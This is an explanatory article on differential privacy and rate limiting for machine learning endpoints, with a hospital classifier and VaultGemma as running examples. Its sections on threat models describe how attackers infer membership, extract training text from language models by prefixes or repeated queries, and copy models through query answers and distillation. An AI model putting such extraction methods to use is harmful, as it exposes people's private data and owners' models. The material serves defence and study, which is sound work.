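# Differential privacy and rate limiting as defences for machine learning endpoints

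## What a model endpoint exposes and who attacks it

A machine learning endpoint is a network address at which a deployed model takes inputs and returns outputs, usually through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of requests that other programs may send. The model runs on the operator's own servers and answers callers the operator mostly does not know. Some of those callers try to find out whose data the model was trained on, extract training text, copy the model, or use up its computing power. Differential privacy (DP) defends against such attacks by adding calibrated random noise during training or to the model's answers, which limits how much any single training record can affect what a caller sees. Rate limiting caps how much a caller may request in a given time. Which defence helps depends on the attacker's goal and how many queries the attack takes.

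### Two endpoints and what they return

A hospital might train a diagnostic classifier on its patients' records and let clinicians elsewhere query it through an endpoint. A clinician sends a patient's measurements, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory values, and the endpoint returns a diagnosis. It may return only a label, "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", or it may add a probability for each class, such as 0.93 for pneumonia and 0.07 against. Clinicians want these confidence scores because 0.93 and 0.51 call for different treatment. Attackers want them because a high-precision score carries more information about the model's parameters than a label does. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr et al., 2016) reviewed five machine learning services and found that four of them (Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML) returned high-precision scores along with the label.

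The other running example is a commercial language model. A caller sends a prompt and gets text back. The model writes the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which can exceed 100,000 tokens, and a decoding procedure picks the next token from the more likely ones. The API may return only the text, or it may also return the probabilities of the k most likely tokens at each step, called the "top-k" probabilities. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) compares what commercial APIs disclose and whether callers can adjust the decoding, for instance by changing the temperature, which sets how random the choice of token is.

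| API | Token probabilities returned | Caller can adjust decoding |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5 | None | No |
| Anthropic Claude | None | Yes |
| Azure OpenAI | Top 5 | Yes |
| OpenAI GPT-4 | Top 20 | Yes |
| Google Gemini | Top 20 | Yes |

As the two OpenAI rows show, a provider may change its policy from one model to the next.

*Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on a small open model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, fine-tuned for the study on school mathematics. The 20 likeliest tokens held about 82% of the probability on average, so a caller who sees their probabilities lacks only the 18% spread over the other tokens. A caller learns much less from an API that returns relative scores without the total needed to turn them into probabilities, because two distributions that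 fit the same 20 scores can differ by about 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. Hiding the scores does not prevent copying, however. In the same experiments, a copy trained on generated text gained 96% of the skill that fine-tuning had added, compared with 12% for a copy trained on top-k scores.

### Four abuses

Whether a system is secure depends on the threat model, a statement of what the attacker can and cannot do. *Data Privacy and Security*, a 2023 MIT lecture, gives the example of an image-recognition API. The attacker can send any image, natural or not, and may know the model's architecture from a published paper. They cannot see the model's internal activations or send more than 1,000 queries an hour, and they will not spend more than $100,000 on computing, because past that point the model is not worth stealing.

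The four abuses that follow require only that the attacker can submit inputs and receive predictions. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls this query access in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. A prudent operator assumes that the attacker also knows which defences are running. The attacker does not have the model's weights, and rate limiting depends on this assumption. If the hospital offered its model for download, as a hospital in the MIT lecture does, an attacker could query a private copy indefinitely and rate limiting would have no effect.

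Membership inference is an attack that decides whether a given record was in the training data. The answer alone can be damaging. If the hospital trained its classifier only on patients with HIV, anyone who confirms that a person's record was in the set learns that person's diagnosis. The attacker must already have the record or a good guess at it. Training reduces a model's error on its training examples, so models tend to be more confident about those examples than about new ones. In the simplest attack, the attacker submits the record and checks whether the model's error falls below a threshold. In more elaborate attacks, the attacker first trains "shadow" models on similar data, some with a given record and some without, to learn how the outputs differ. This training can take a lot of computation, but it happens away from the endpoint, where the attack may take only one query per person.

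In training-data extraction, the attacker tries to make the model emit text from its training data, such as an email, a private key that a programmer left in a code repository, or a chapter of a novel. This mainly threatens the language model, since the hospital's classifier returns no text, though related attacks try to reconstruct records from a classifier's answers. In a targeted attack, the attacker supplies the beginning of a known passage and tries to get the model to produce the rest. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), for example, describes runs that start from a prefix of a book's first chapter. In an untargeted attack, the attacker generates a lot of text and then uses membership inference to pick out the parts that probably came from the training set.

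The number of queries needed to extract a passage varies widely between passages, so Liu and his co-authors measure the difficulty of extraction in queries. An API reaches level b if an attacker needs at least 2^b queries on average to obtain any protected passage of a given length. At b = 0, one query is enough, because every next token of some passage is the model's first choice. Other passages appear only in some of the model's outputs, so repeating the query raises the chance of extracting them. If each try succeeds with probability p, then at least one of n independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a passage that comes out on average once in 1,000 tries, 1,000 queries give the attacker a 63% chance and 3,000 queries about 95%.

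In model extraction, the attacker uses a model's answers to reconstruct its parameters or to train a copy, called a surrogate. Tramèr and colleagues list mostly commercial or tactical motives. A thief can stop paying for queries, and a spammer can privately test messages against a stolen filter until one gets through. A copy can also help with attacks on the training data, many of which work better when the attacker has the model's parameters.

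For simple models, algebra gives the number of queries needed to copy them. Suppose the hospital's classifier is a logistic regression, which multiplies each of d measurements by a weight, adds a constant, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The conversion function is public and reversible, so every score gives the attacker one linear equation in the d weights and the constant. An attacker can therefore recover the model with d + 1 well-chosen queries, or 31 queries for 30 measurements. Against real services, Tramèr and his co-authors needed between 650 and 4,013 queries per model, and for some model types up to 100 times as many when the endpoint returned only labels. There is no such short system of equations for a whole language model. A copyist usually trains another model on its answers instead, a technique called distillation, which is legitimate when the owner permits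 it. The number of queries then grows with the size of the training set that the copyist wants.

Exhaustion of compute differs from the other three in that the attacker learns nothing. The aim is to slow the service for other users or run up the operator's bill. NIST classes it as an attack on availability, and calls it an energy-latency attack when the caller picks inputs that take unusual time and energy to process. The attack has no minimum number of queries, because the harm is the number of queries multiplied by the compute each one uses. A small classifier does about the same arithmetic for every row of measurements, so an attacker needs many queries. A language model is easier to burden, because a long prompt that asks for a long answer takes far more compute than a greeting.

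### The guarantee of differential privacy

Differential privacy is a property of an algorithm, and the algorithm has to be random. Write M for the hospital's training procedure, including the noise it adds. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Let D be the hospital's dataset, and D′ the same dataset without one patient, Anna. M(D) is the model trained on D. S is any set of outcomes, such as all the models that would score Anna's record above 0.9. Pr is the probability over M's random choices, with the data held fixed. The factor e^ε (e is about 2.718) limits how much more likely Anna's record can make such an outcome. Since D and D′ can be swapped in the definition, it also limits how much less likely her record can make it. δ is a small amount by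 which the probability may exceed the limit.

With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an outcome that has a 1% chance without Anna's data has at most a 2.7% chance with it. An attacker who starts from even odds on whether she was in the data can guess right at most 73% of the time, whatever the method. At ε = 0.1, the 1% chance can rise to at most 1.1%. At ε = 10, a probability can grow by a factor of up to about 22,000, so the bound rules out little. Large values are common. For example, NIST gives ε = 19.61 for the 2020 US census release. The bound describes the worst case, and the real leakage may be far smaller, but the formula alone cannot show that at such values.

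δ needs more care than its size suggests. An algorithm that publishes each record in full with probability 1 in 100,000 satisfies the definition with δ = 0.00001. Run on 100,000 patients, it exposes one of them on average. For this reason δ should be much smaller than one divided by the number of records.

An old survey method shows how noise produces the guarantee. Each participant who faces an embarrassing question flips a coin in private. On tails they answer truthfully. On heads they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is. A person whose true answer is yes then says "yes" with probability 3/4, and a person whose true answer is no says it with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so the method is differentially private with ε = ln 3, about 1.1. A single "yes" doesn't prove that the person's true answer is yes, but the researcher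 can still estimate the share of true yeses in a large group because the coins distort the total by a known amount. Training a model privately is harder, and the usual algorithm, DP-SGD, adds noise to the training updates.

The guarantee covers only what Anna's participation adds. If the classifier learns from thousands of patients that smokers get a certain disease, it will predict the disease for Anna, a smoker, whether or not her record was in the data. That prediction may be unwelcome to her, but it does not breach differential privacy.

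Four further points determine what a stated ε is worth at an endpoint:

- Post-processing: nothing that anyone computes from a differentially private output can weaken its guarantee. If training was private, then the model is such an output, every answer is a computation on it, and the ten-millionth query costs Anna no more than the first.
- Composition: privacy losses add up when an operator uses the same data again. Twelve monthly retrainings on the same records at ε = 1 come to ε = 12 under the simplest accounting, and an operator who adds noise to each answer, in place of training privately, spends some privacy on every query.
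- Group privacy: the protection thins out for groups of records. With δ = 0, a guarantee of ε for one record becomes kε for k records together.
- The privacy unit: this is whatever counts as one record in the definition, such as a hospital visit, a document or a person. If the hospital counts visits and Anna came five times, ε = 1 per visit means ε = 5 for Anna.

In a 2023 draft of its differential privacy guidance, NIST treated ε and the privacy unit together as the most direct measure of a guarantee's strength. A patient can learn very little from ε without knowing the unit. NIST published the final version as *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025).

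### What a rate limit does

A rate limit caps use per unit of time, like the 1,000 queries an hour in the MIT example. A quota caps total use. The server keeps a count for each caller, often with a scheme called a token bucket, and refuses or delays requests over the limit. This works only if the operator can tell callers apart, which is doubtful when one person can open many accounts. Limiting queries also doesn't reduce how much information each answer reveals.

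The more queries an attack needs, the more a rate limit slows it. At 1,000 queries an hour, a single account can run the 4,013-query extraction in just over four hours, while an attack that needs a million queries takes about six weeks. The limit does not slow a membership test that needs only one query. NIST lists query limits among the mitigations for model extraction but warns that motivated attackers with enough resources can get around them.

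The same document also states that differential privacy gives no guarantee against model extraction, because it protects the training data and not the model. That protection holds however many queries arrive, but a hospital that trained its classifier with a very small ε could still have its model copied or its endpoint overloaded by an attacker who sent enough queries. Rate limiting restricts use of the endpoint but doesn't control what the answers contain. With a strict rate limit and no differential privacy, the hospital could delay extraction for weeks, but a single query could still reveal private information about Anna.

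## Training a model with differential privacy

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains a neural network in small steps. At each step, the program takes a batch of records, measures the model's error on them (the loss), and computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. It then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. A patient's record affects the finished model only through the gradients, so a training program can protect the record by limiting their size and adding random noise to them. DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016, does this. Demelius, Kern and Trügler (2023), in *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning*, call it the most popular algorithm for private deep learning.

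### One step by hand

A step of DP-SGD goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch at random. Every record enters it independently with the same probability q, so the batch size varies from step to step.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each record in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient. If its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is greater than a fixed number C, shrink it to length C.
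4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add to each entry of the sum a random number from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation σC. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
6. Divide by the expected batch size B.
7. Multiply by the learning rate η, which sets the size of the step, and subtract the result from the parameters.

In one line, with g_i for the gradient of record i and z for a list of independent random numbers with standard deviation 1:

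new w = w − (η/B) · (Σ clip(g_i, C) + σC·z)

Suppose the hospital's classifier has only two weights, currently (1, 2), and the batch contains B = 4 patients. Let C = 1, σ = 1 and η = 0.5.

| Patient | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Ben | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, −0.4) |
| Carla | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0) |
| David | (0, 2) | 2 | (0, 1) |

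The clipped gradients add up to (1.5, 1.4). Suppose the noise is (−0.7, 0.2), so the noisy sum is (0.8, 1.6). Dividing by 4 gives (0.2, 0.4), half of that is (0.1, 0.2), and the new weights are (0.9, 1.8).

Without Anna, the sum before noise would have been (0.9, 0.6), but different noise could still have produced (0.8, 1.6). The density of the Gaussian noise is proportional to e^(−d²/2), where d is the distance between the noisy sum and the sum before noise. The squared distance is 0.53 with Anna and 1.01 without her, so the noisy sum is e^((1.01 − 0.53)/2) = e^0.24 ≈ 1.27 times as likely with her as without her. The exponent, 0.24, is the privacy loss of this outcome. Someone who knew everything about the other three patients and gave even odds on Anna's presence would raise the probability to 56% after seeing the noisy sum.

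Each record's gradient has to be clipped separately, before averaging. Ordinary training sometimes clips the gradient of the whole batch to keep training stable, but Demelius and colleagues point out that this is a different operation. In the example, with C = 1, clipping only the batch average would let Anna's record shift it by 0.54. Clipping each record's gradient first limits her influence to C/B = 0.25, however unusual her record is, and the noise is calibrated to that limit.

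### Adding up the loss over all steps

The loss of 0.24 came from one draw of noise. Another draw could have produced a larger loss, or a negative one if the result had fitted the sum without Anna better. Every step uses the same records, so the operator needs the distribution of the total loss over the whole run. Calculating this distribution is called privacy accounting. Roughly, δ is the probability that the total exceeds ε. Losses with opposite signs partly cancel, so the total grows more slowly than the sum of each step's worst-case loss.

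In practice, the operator usually chooses ε, δ, the batch size and the number of steps, and accounting software calculates the σ needed. A more exact calculation allows less noise for the same guarantee. *JAX-Privacy* (McKenna, Andrew and colleagues, 2026), which describes Google's software library for private training, calls the resulting utility "free" because the training algorithm stays the same.

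Choosing batches at random reduces the privacy loss much further, an effect called privacy amplification by subsampling. The calculation for Anna assumed an observer who knew that her record, if the hospital had it, was in this batch. Suppose instead that each record enters a batch with probability 1 in 100, and that outsiders never learn which ones did. Then even if Anna is in the dataset, her record is used in only 1 step out of 100 on average. The ratio drops from 1.27 to 0.99 + 0.01 × 1.27 = 1.0027, and the privacy loss drops from 0.24 to 0.0027.

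The privacy guarantee depends on how the training program draws its batches. The usual analysis assumes Poisson sampling, in which each record is included in each batch independently at random. Many programs instead shuffle the data and read through them in batches of fixed size, so every record appears once per pass. McKenna and colleagues note that researchers commonly accept this substitution because it hardly affects the model's quality, but that it invalidates the privacy guarantee.

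Some newer alternatives to DP-SGD correlate the noise across steps, so that noise from an early step partly cancels later. PATE (private aggregation of teacher ensembles) would suit the hospital if it had unlabelled public records. The hospital would split its patients into groups, train a "teacher" model on each group, and let the teachers vote on the diagnosis for each public record. It would then add noise to the vote counts, train a "student" model on the winning labels, and put only the student on the endpoint. Near and colleagues note in their 2023 draft that PATE can be more accurate than DP-SGD at the same level of privacy, but requires training many models.

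### VaultGemma's settings

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters that its developers trained with DP-SGD from the first step. The VaultGemma Team (2025), in *VaultGemma*, reports these settings:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Training steps | 100,000 |
| Expected batch size | 517,989 sequences |
| Noise multiplier σ | 0.614 |
| ε | at most 2.0 |
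| δ | at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The noise multiplier, σ = 0.614, is small. A single step on the whole dataset with this σ would have an ε of about 11 at the same δ, yet VaultGemma's ε was 2 after 100,000 steps.

Subsampling accounts for the difference. The team cut the training data, 13 trillion tokens of mostly English web documents, code and science articles, into about 12.7 billion sequences of 1,024 tokens. With a batch size of 517,989, each sequence has about a 1 in 24,500 chance of entering a given step, so it takes part in about four of the 100,000 steps. A hospital with 100,000 patients could not copy these settings, because every patient would be in every batch and subsampling would provide no privacy amplification.

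The batch also has to be huge because the model has so many parameters. DP-SGD adds noise to every entry of the gradient, so the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of parameters. For a billion parameters, noise with standard deviation 0.614C per entry has a length of about 19,000C. If a batch has 1,000 sequences and each gradient is clipped to length C, their sum has a length of at most 1,000C, even if they all point the same way, so the noise would be far larger. The sum for VaultGemma's batch can reach about 518,000C. Real gradients point in different directions, so the actual sum is a good deal shorter, but it may still stand out from the noise.

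A larger batch also raises each sequence's chance of being drawn, which weakens privacy somewhat, so the developers had to balance the two effects. In a blog post also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) describe experiments on how the quality of a private model depends on its size, the number of training steps and the noise-batch ratio, which is the amount of noise relative to the batch size. Their main advice is to train a much smaller model with a much larger batch than one would without privacy. They also found that loosening ε brings diminishing returns unless the operator adds computing power or data. The team shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens to free computation for larger batches.

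Poisson sampling produces batches of varying size, but specialised chips work best with a constant size. The team ran 2,048 chips, each working on four sequences at a time, and accumulated 64 rounds before each update, so each batch could hold 524,288 sequences. The software fills empty places with dummy sequences, which took up less than 2% of the batch, and would cut off any excess. An excess almost never happens, because the number of sequences drawn typically varies by only about 720 around its average. The privacy accounting includes this truncation.

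### What a sequence-level guarantee covers

VaultGemma's privacy unit is one sequence of 1,024 tokens. The team built the sequences by packing short documents together and splitting long ones. A person's email might therefore share a sequence with a recipe, while a long court judgment about that person might fill ten sequences. The mix also contains repeats, because the team gave better sources more weight by sampling their documents more often, up to seven times in the extreme case but fewer than three for most sources. The guarantee treats each copy as a separate record.

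Group privacy gives the guarantee for something that appears in several sequences. Remove one sequence, and the probability of an outcome can change by a factor of e^ε plus δ. Remove another, and the same inequality applies to the result of the first removal, so the factors multiply and the earlier δ grows too. After k removals the guarantee is

ε_k = kε and δ_k = δ · (1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)) = δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

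For ε = 2 and k = 7, this gives ε = 14 and δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ × 188,000, or about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Suppose the training data contain a random nine-digit patient number. A model trained without that number would have a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing it in a single attempt. The table gives the highest probability of a correct guess that the guarantee allows when the number appeared in k sequences.

| Sequences with the number | ε | δ | Highest allowed chance per attempt |
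|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 in 130 million |
| 2 | 4 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 in 18 million |
| 3 | 6 | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 2.4 million |
| 7 | 14 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 800 |

For thirteen or more sequences, δ in this formula is greater than 1 and the guarantee is empty. The formula gives upper limits, and accounting designed for groups can give tighter ones. Even so, differential privacy strongly protects a secret that appears in one place but may give no protection to one that many pages repeat. Sinha and McKenna similarly write that if a fact occurs in a single sequence, VaultGemma's answers will be statistically similar to those of a model that never trained on that sequence, but that the model will generally be able to state a fact that many sequences contain.

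They add that user-level privacy, which treats all of one person's data as one record, would be better wherever the operator can tell whose data are whose. The hospital can, so it would group Anna's five visits, compute one gradient for all of them, and clip that to length C. Alternatively, it could keep at most a fixed number of visits per patient and add enough noise to hide that many. In their draft, Near and colleagues call the user level the safest default and warn about limits that reset. If the hospital capped contributions per month, the guarantee would protect what happened to Anna in one month but not a treatment that continued all year.

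A web corpus has no such list of owners. Near and his co-authors give the example of an email in which one person describes another, where it is unclear whose privacy a release would violate.

### Why a privately trained model needs no query cap

Differential privacy is preserved under post-processing, so answering queries with a model trained this way uses no privacy budget, however many answers the endpoint gives. Google published VaultGemma's weights for anyone to download, so it cannot limit queries to the model. The training data has the same guarantee as it would if the model were available only through an endpoint that allowed ten queries a day.

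Unlimited queries still give an attacker more guesses. A million independent guesses at a nine-digit number in one training sequence would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of success without any help from the training data. With that help, the guarantee allows a chance of at most about 7.4 in 1,000. It limits how much the sequence improves the attacker's chances over the entire series of queries.

The hospital has to protect its raw data by other means. Near and colleagues note in their draft guidance that after a one-time private release the operator can archive the original data under high security or delete them, whereas a system that computes noisy answers from the data has to keep them available. They also warn that differential privacy in one release does not protect other releases. If the hospital puts a private classifier on one endpoint and a classifier trained normally on the same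 patients on another, the second can leak as much as it would on its own.

The guarantee doesn't cover what callers type either. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) tested this with GPT-2 Small, an old, small language model, fine-tuned with DP-SGD on 8,000 passages at ε = 2, 4 and 8. The model then processed 1,500 passages it had not seen, and an attack used its internal activations, the numbers a model computes while processing a text, to pick out which passage had produced them. The attack succeeded every time at every ε. Ordinary API callers don't see these activations, so the result matters mainly where one company runs part of a model and passes the activations on to another. Likewise, if the hospital's language model reads Anna's file as part of a prompt, private training doesn't protect the file in that prompt, because it protects only the records used in training.

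### Private fine-tuning of a public model

Few organisations have 13 trillion tokens. A more common approach is to take a model that someone else has trained on public text and continue training it with DP-SGD on a smaller private dataset. The model has already learned the language from the public text, so it only has to learn the special task from the private data, which takes fewer steps. The operator can also train only part of the model, which reduces the number of gradient entries that receive noise. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), for example, keeps the original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices.

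Researchers have applied private fine-tuning to models of quite different sizes:

- *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) used LoRA on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Its authors chose GPT-J because its pretraining data are public and have a known cut-off date, so they could be sure that it had seen nothing from after 2020.
- *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) fine-tuned a large code-completion model on private code, with a view to personalised suggestions for a user or project.
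- McKenna and colleagues report that Google has fine-tuned models with several billion parameters on thousands of machines.

The choice of public data matters too. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) presents DP-MixMin, a method for choosing the mixture of public datasets to pretrain on. The paper then fine-tunes GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters) on mathematical web pages and on emails from the energy company Enron, training only the last two layers and the output layer because of limited memory. At ε = 1, the better mixture lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, by about 13% on the mathematical text compared with an even mixture. For the emails, the paper uses a user-level guarantee and excludes received messages, forwarded messages and duplicated threads, since those have several authors. This is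 a sensible way to make the guarantee meaningful, but a company that wanted to train on its full mailboxes would still have to deal with messages written by more than one person.

The guarantee in all these cases covers only the private records. The VaultGemma Team repeats an objection from a 2024 paper by Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini that calling such a model "private" creates a false sense of security. The model may have memorised someone's address or medical history from public data before the private training began, and fine-tuning does not erase it. The risk is greater if the weights are published, because attackers can examine them without restriction. The data is "public" only in the sense that a crawler could reach it, and the people it describes may never have agreed to its use.

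The objection is partly about how the hospital describes its model. If it fine-tunes a public model on its patients' notes at ε = 1 per patient, its promise to those patients is true, but it covers only the notes. If a patient's diagnosis also appears on a public web page used in pretraining, that page has no protection, so the hospital should not describe the whole model as private. Fine-tuning without differential privacy would leave both the notes and the web page unprotected. Pretraining privately, as Google did, protects the pretraining data too, but the guarantee is weaker than a per-person one, and the resulting model performs about as well as an ordinary model from five years earlier.

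VaultGemma seems to have had no privately pretrained successor by late 2026. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, from September 2026, still used it to study the effects of private pretraining. The private models in the other 2026 papers are public models fine-tuned with differential privacy.

### How to judge a vendor's claim

A vendor might offer the hospital a diagnostic model that is "differentially private, with ε = 1.45". Claims like this were one reason Near and colleagues wrote their guidelines. NIST gives the example of a vendor that promises its software makes it impossible to re-identify anyone, which differential privacy cannot guarantee.

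The hospital should ask for δ before it compares ε with anything. In an example from the 2023 draft by Near and colleagues, the same algorithm can have ε = 1.45 with δ = 0.01, or ε = 4.39 with δ = 10⁻²⁰, because some forms of the guarantee allow a smaller δ in exchange for a larger ε. With 100,000 patients, δ = 0.01 allows about 1,000 full disclosures. The algorithm in the example would not make them, but the hospital could not tell that from the vendor's ε and δ alone. The draft recommends that vendors report the original parameters, so that others can convert them to the same δ.

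VaultGemma's δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ is slightly larger than one divided by its 12.7 billion sequences, so it misses the usual rule that δ should be far below one divided by the number of sequences. But Gaussian noise doesn't cause the sudden full disclosures that the rule guards against, and the draft treats the exact δ as less critical for algorithms that use Gaussian noise.

The draft reports a consensus that ε values up to 1 give strong protection in most situations. In experiments, values towards 20, like the census figure, have not always protected people, though they sometimes may. An ε of 1.45 per patient would give much stronger protection than the same ε per visit, and Near and his co-authors consider the privacy unit in many ways more important than ε.

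The remaining questions concern how the vendor arrived at the numbers. The final guidelines keep the draft's "differential privacy pyramid", in which ε and the privacy unit stand at the top and rest on such things as a correct algorithm, secure storage and a realistic view of who might attack. VaultGemma's documentation answers most of what the hospital would want to know about training:

| Question | Answer for VaultGemma |
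|---|---|
| What are ε and δ? | At most 2.0 and 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| What is one record? | A sequence of 1,024 tokens, with repeats counted separately |
| Which data does the guarantee cover? | All the pretraining text, though the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, came from a non-private process |
| How did the program draw batches? | Truncated Poisson sampling, with accounting to match |
| What does the accounting compare? | Training with a sequence, and training where that sequence contributes a gradient of zero |
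| Which software did the developers use? | Google's public libraries for private training and accounting |

The question about software may be the most important one for a small vendor. A programming error in ordinary training usually makes the model learn badly. McKenna and colleagues warn that an error in private training often makes it learn better. If the program adds too little noise, the model's accuracy goes up, so nobody has a reason to look for the mistake. Near and his co-authors strongly recommend tested libraries over custom code for the same reason.

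An audit can catch some of these errors. The auditor adds specially made records, called canaries, to the training data, each with a known probability, and then tries to tell from the finished model which ones were included. The auditor's success rate gives a lower bound on the true ε. If the vendor claims ε = 1.45 and the audit finds a lower bound of 3, the code or the accounting is wrong. A low bound is only weak evidence that the claim is correct, because a better attack might find more leakage. Audit results are often far below the claimed ε, partly because the formal analysis assumes an attacker with unrealistic advantages, such as access to every intermediate version of the model.

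The hospital could also compare the offer with other deployments. The public has learned about these mainly from scattered technical papers, blog posts and talks, according to *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025). OpenDP's *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* (2025) announced a public collection in which organisations can describe their deployments and see the choices of others. NIST's *Now Available for Comment! A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (September 2025) proposed that NIST host the registry. The entries come from the community, so the hospital would still have to ask the vendor for evidence that its numbers are right.

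## What private training costs in accuracy, facts and compute

DP-SGD limits how much any single record can change a model, whether the record holds a secret or something useful. When thousands of records share a pattern, they move the parameters in the same direction, and their combined effect grows faster than the noise. The noise can hide a pattern that appears in only a few records, so a private model tends to lose rare patterns first.

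### Why rare patterns go first

Suppose k records contain the same pattern. Each enters a batch with probability q, and each time it can push the parameters towards that pattern by at most C, the clipping length. Over T steps their pushes add up to at most k·q·T·C. The noise in the same direction has a standard deviation of σC√T by then. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore at most

k · q · √T / σ

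With VaultGemma's settings this comes to about 0.021 per sequence, so the gradients of roughly 48 sequences would have to point in exactly the same direction for the signal to match one standard deviation of the noise. Real sequences contain much else besides the pattern, so the true number is higher. The model easily learns a fact that appears on thousands of web pages, but probably not one that appears on only five.

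Clipping adds to the problem by shrinking long gradients, which come from records that the model predicts badly, often the unusual ones. In the worked example of a training step, it cut Anna's gradient to a fifth of its length and left Ben's unchanged. Say a hospital has 90 patients with a common illness, each with a gradient of length 1, and 10 with a rare illness, each with a gradient of length 9. In ordinary training, the two groups have equal influence on the model. With C = 1, the rare group has only a ninth as much influence as the common group, and the added noise can obscure it further.

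### VaultGemma's test scores

VaultGemma's developers compared it with Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and with GPT-2 1.5B, which OpenAI released in 2019. ARC-E consists of easy school science questions, HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of a short description, and SIQA covers everyday social situations. These three are multiple choice, but in TriviaQA the model has to recall the answer without options.

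| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
| TriviaQA | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma trails Gemma 3 most on trivia, where it scores less than a third as high. This fits the calculation above, since many trivia answers appear on few pages.

*VaultGemma* concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years ago. That holds only on average, since VaultGemma scores almost twice as high as GPT-2 on trivia questions but clearly worse on HellaSwag. It also had 13 trillion tokens of modern training data to draw on, far more than GPT-2 used to reach the same level. Not all of the gap to Gemma 3 is due to privacy, because VaultGemma used the data mixture of the older Gemma 2 series and Gemma 3 has a newer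 training recipe.

### Facts and hallucinations

A model that has failed to learn a fact may omit it or generate a false one. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Krithika Ramesh and three colleagues examined which happens. They fine-tuned GPT-J, whose pretraining data stop at 2020, on 20,355 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 articles on AI and 231 on science, all absent from the pretraining data. The privacy unit was a sequence of 512 tokens.

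The researchers then gave each model an article's title and had it write the text. They scored the result with FactScore, which uses a language model to split a text into single claims and check each against a reference, here the real article. The score is the percentage of claims that the reference supports.

| Model | AI topics | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned without DP | 37.7 | 56.1 |
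| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |
| Not fine-tuned | 32.9 | 52.1 |

On AI topics, ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's score by 4.8 points. Private fine-tuning raised it by 0.9 points at ε = 16 and lowered it by 1.3 points at ε = 8, though the drop may be due to chance. On science topics, private fine-tuning produced about a third of the gain from ordinary fine-tuning. Most of the differences between private and ordinary fine-tuning were statistically significant, but the difference at ε = 16 on AI topics was not when each topic counted once.

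The increase in hallucinations that Ramesh and colleagues describe is relative to ordinary fine-tuning. The private models hallucinated about as much as the untouched model, or slightly less on science. So the results mainly show that private fine-tuning taught the model few of the new facts, and that the model still wrote confidently worded articles.

Because an automatic judge can be wrong, five computer science graduate students checked claims from 30 of the AI topics, comparing the ordinary model with the one at ε = 16. On the 15 topics where both models had a FactScore of at least 50%, the students judged 51% of the ordinary model's claims true, against 43% of the private model's, and found support in the source article for 54% against 32%. On the other 15, they judged only 18% and 17% true. The students often disagreed with the automatic judge about support, so the order of the FactScores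 is more reliable than their exact values. The human sample is small, but it suggests that FactScore may understate the difference between the models.

The cause is probably how a private model spreads its probabilities. As ε fell, it took more tokens to cover 90% of the probability at each step. Raising the temperature also flattens the distribution, but it leaves the tokens in the same order. On articles the model had not seen in pretraining, private training changed the order too, so a wrong name could rank above the right one. Ramesh and her co-authors reproduced the effect in a toy model that predicts each word from the previous one. It produced more false statements as they added more noise to its word counts.

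Researchers trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, to measure how often a fact has to recur for the model to learn it. Training ran for 15 passes through the data. Without differential privacy, the model recalled facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all. At ε = 13 and ε = 6, the model learned none of them. These thresholds come from one small experiment. With much more data, an operator can reach the same ε with less noise relative to the batch, so the model learns rarer facts.

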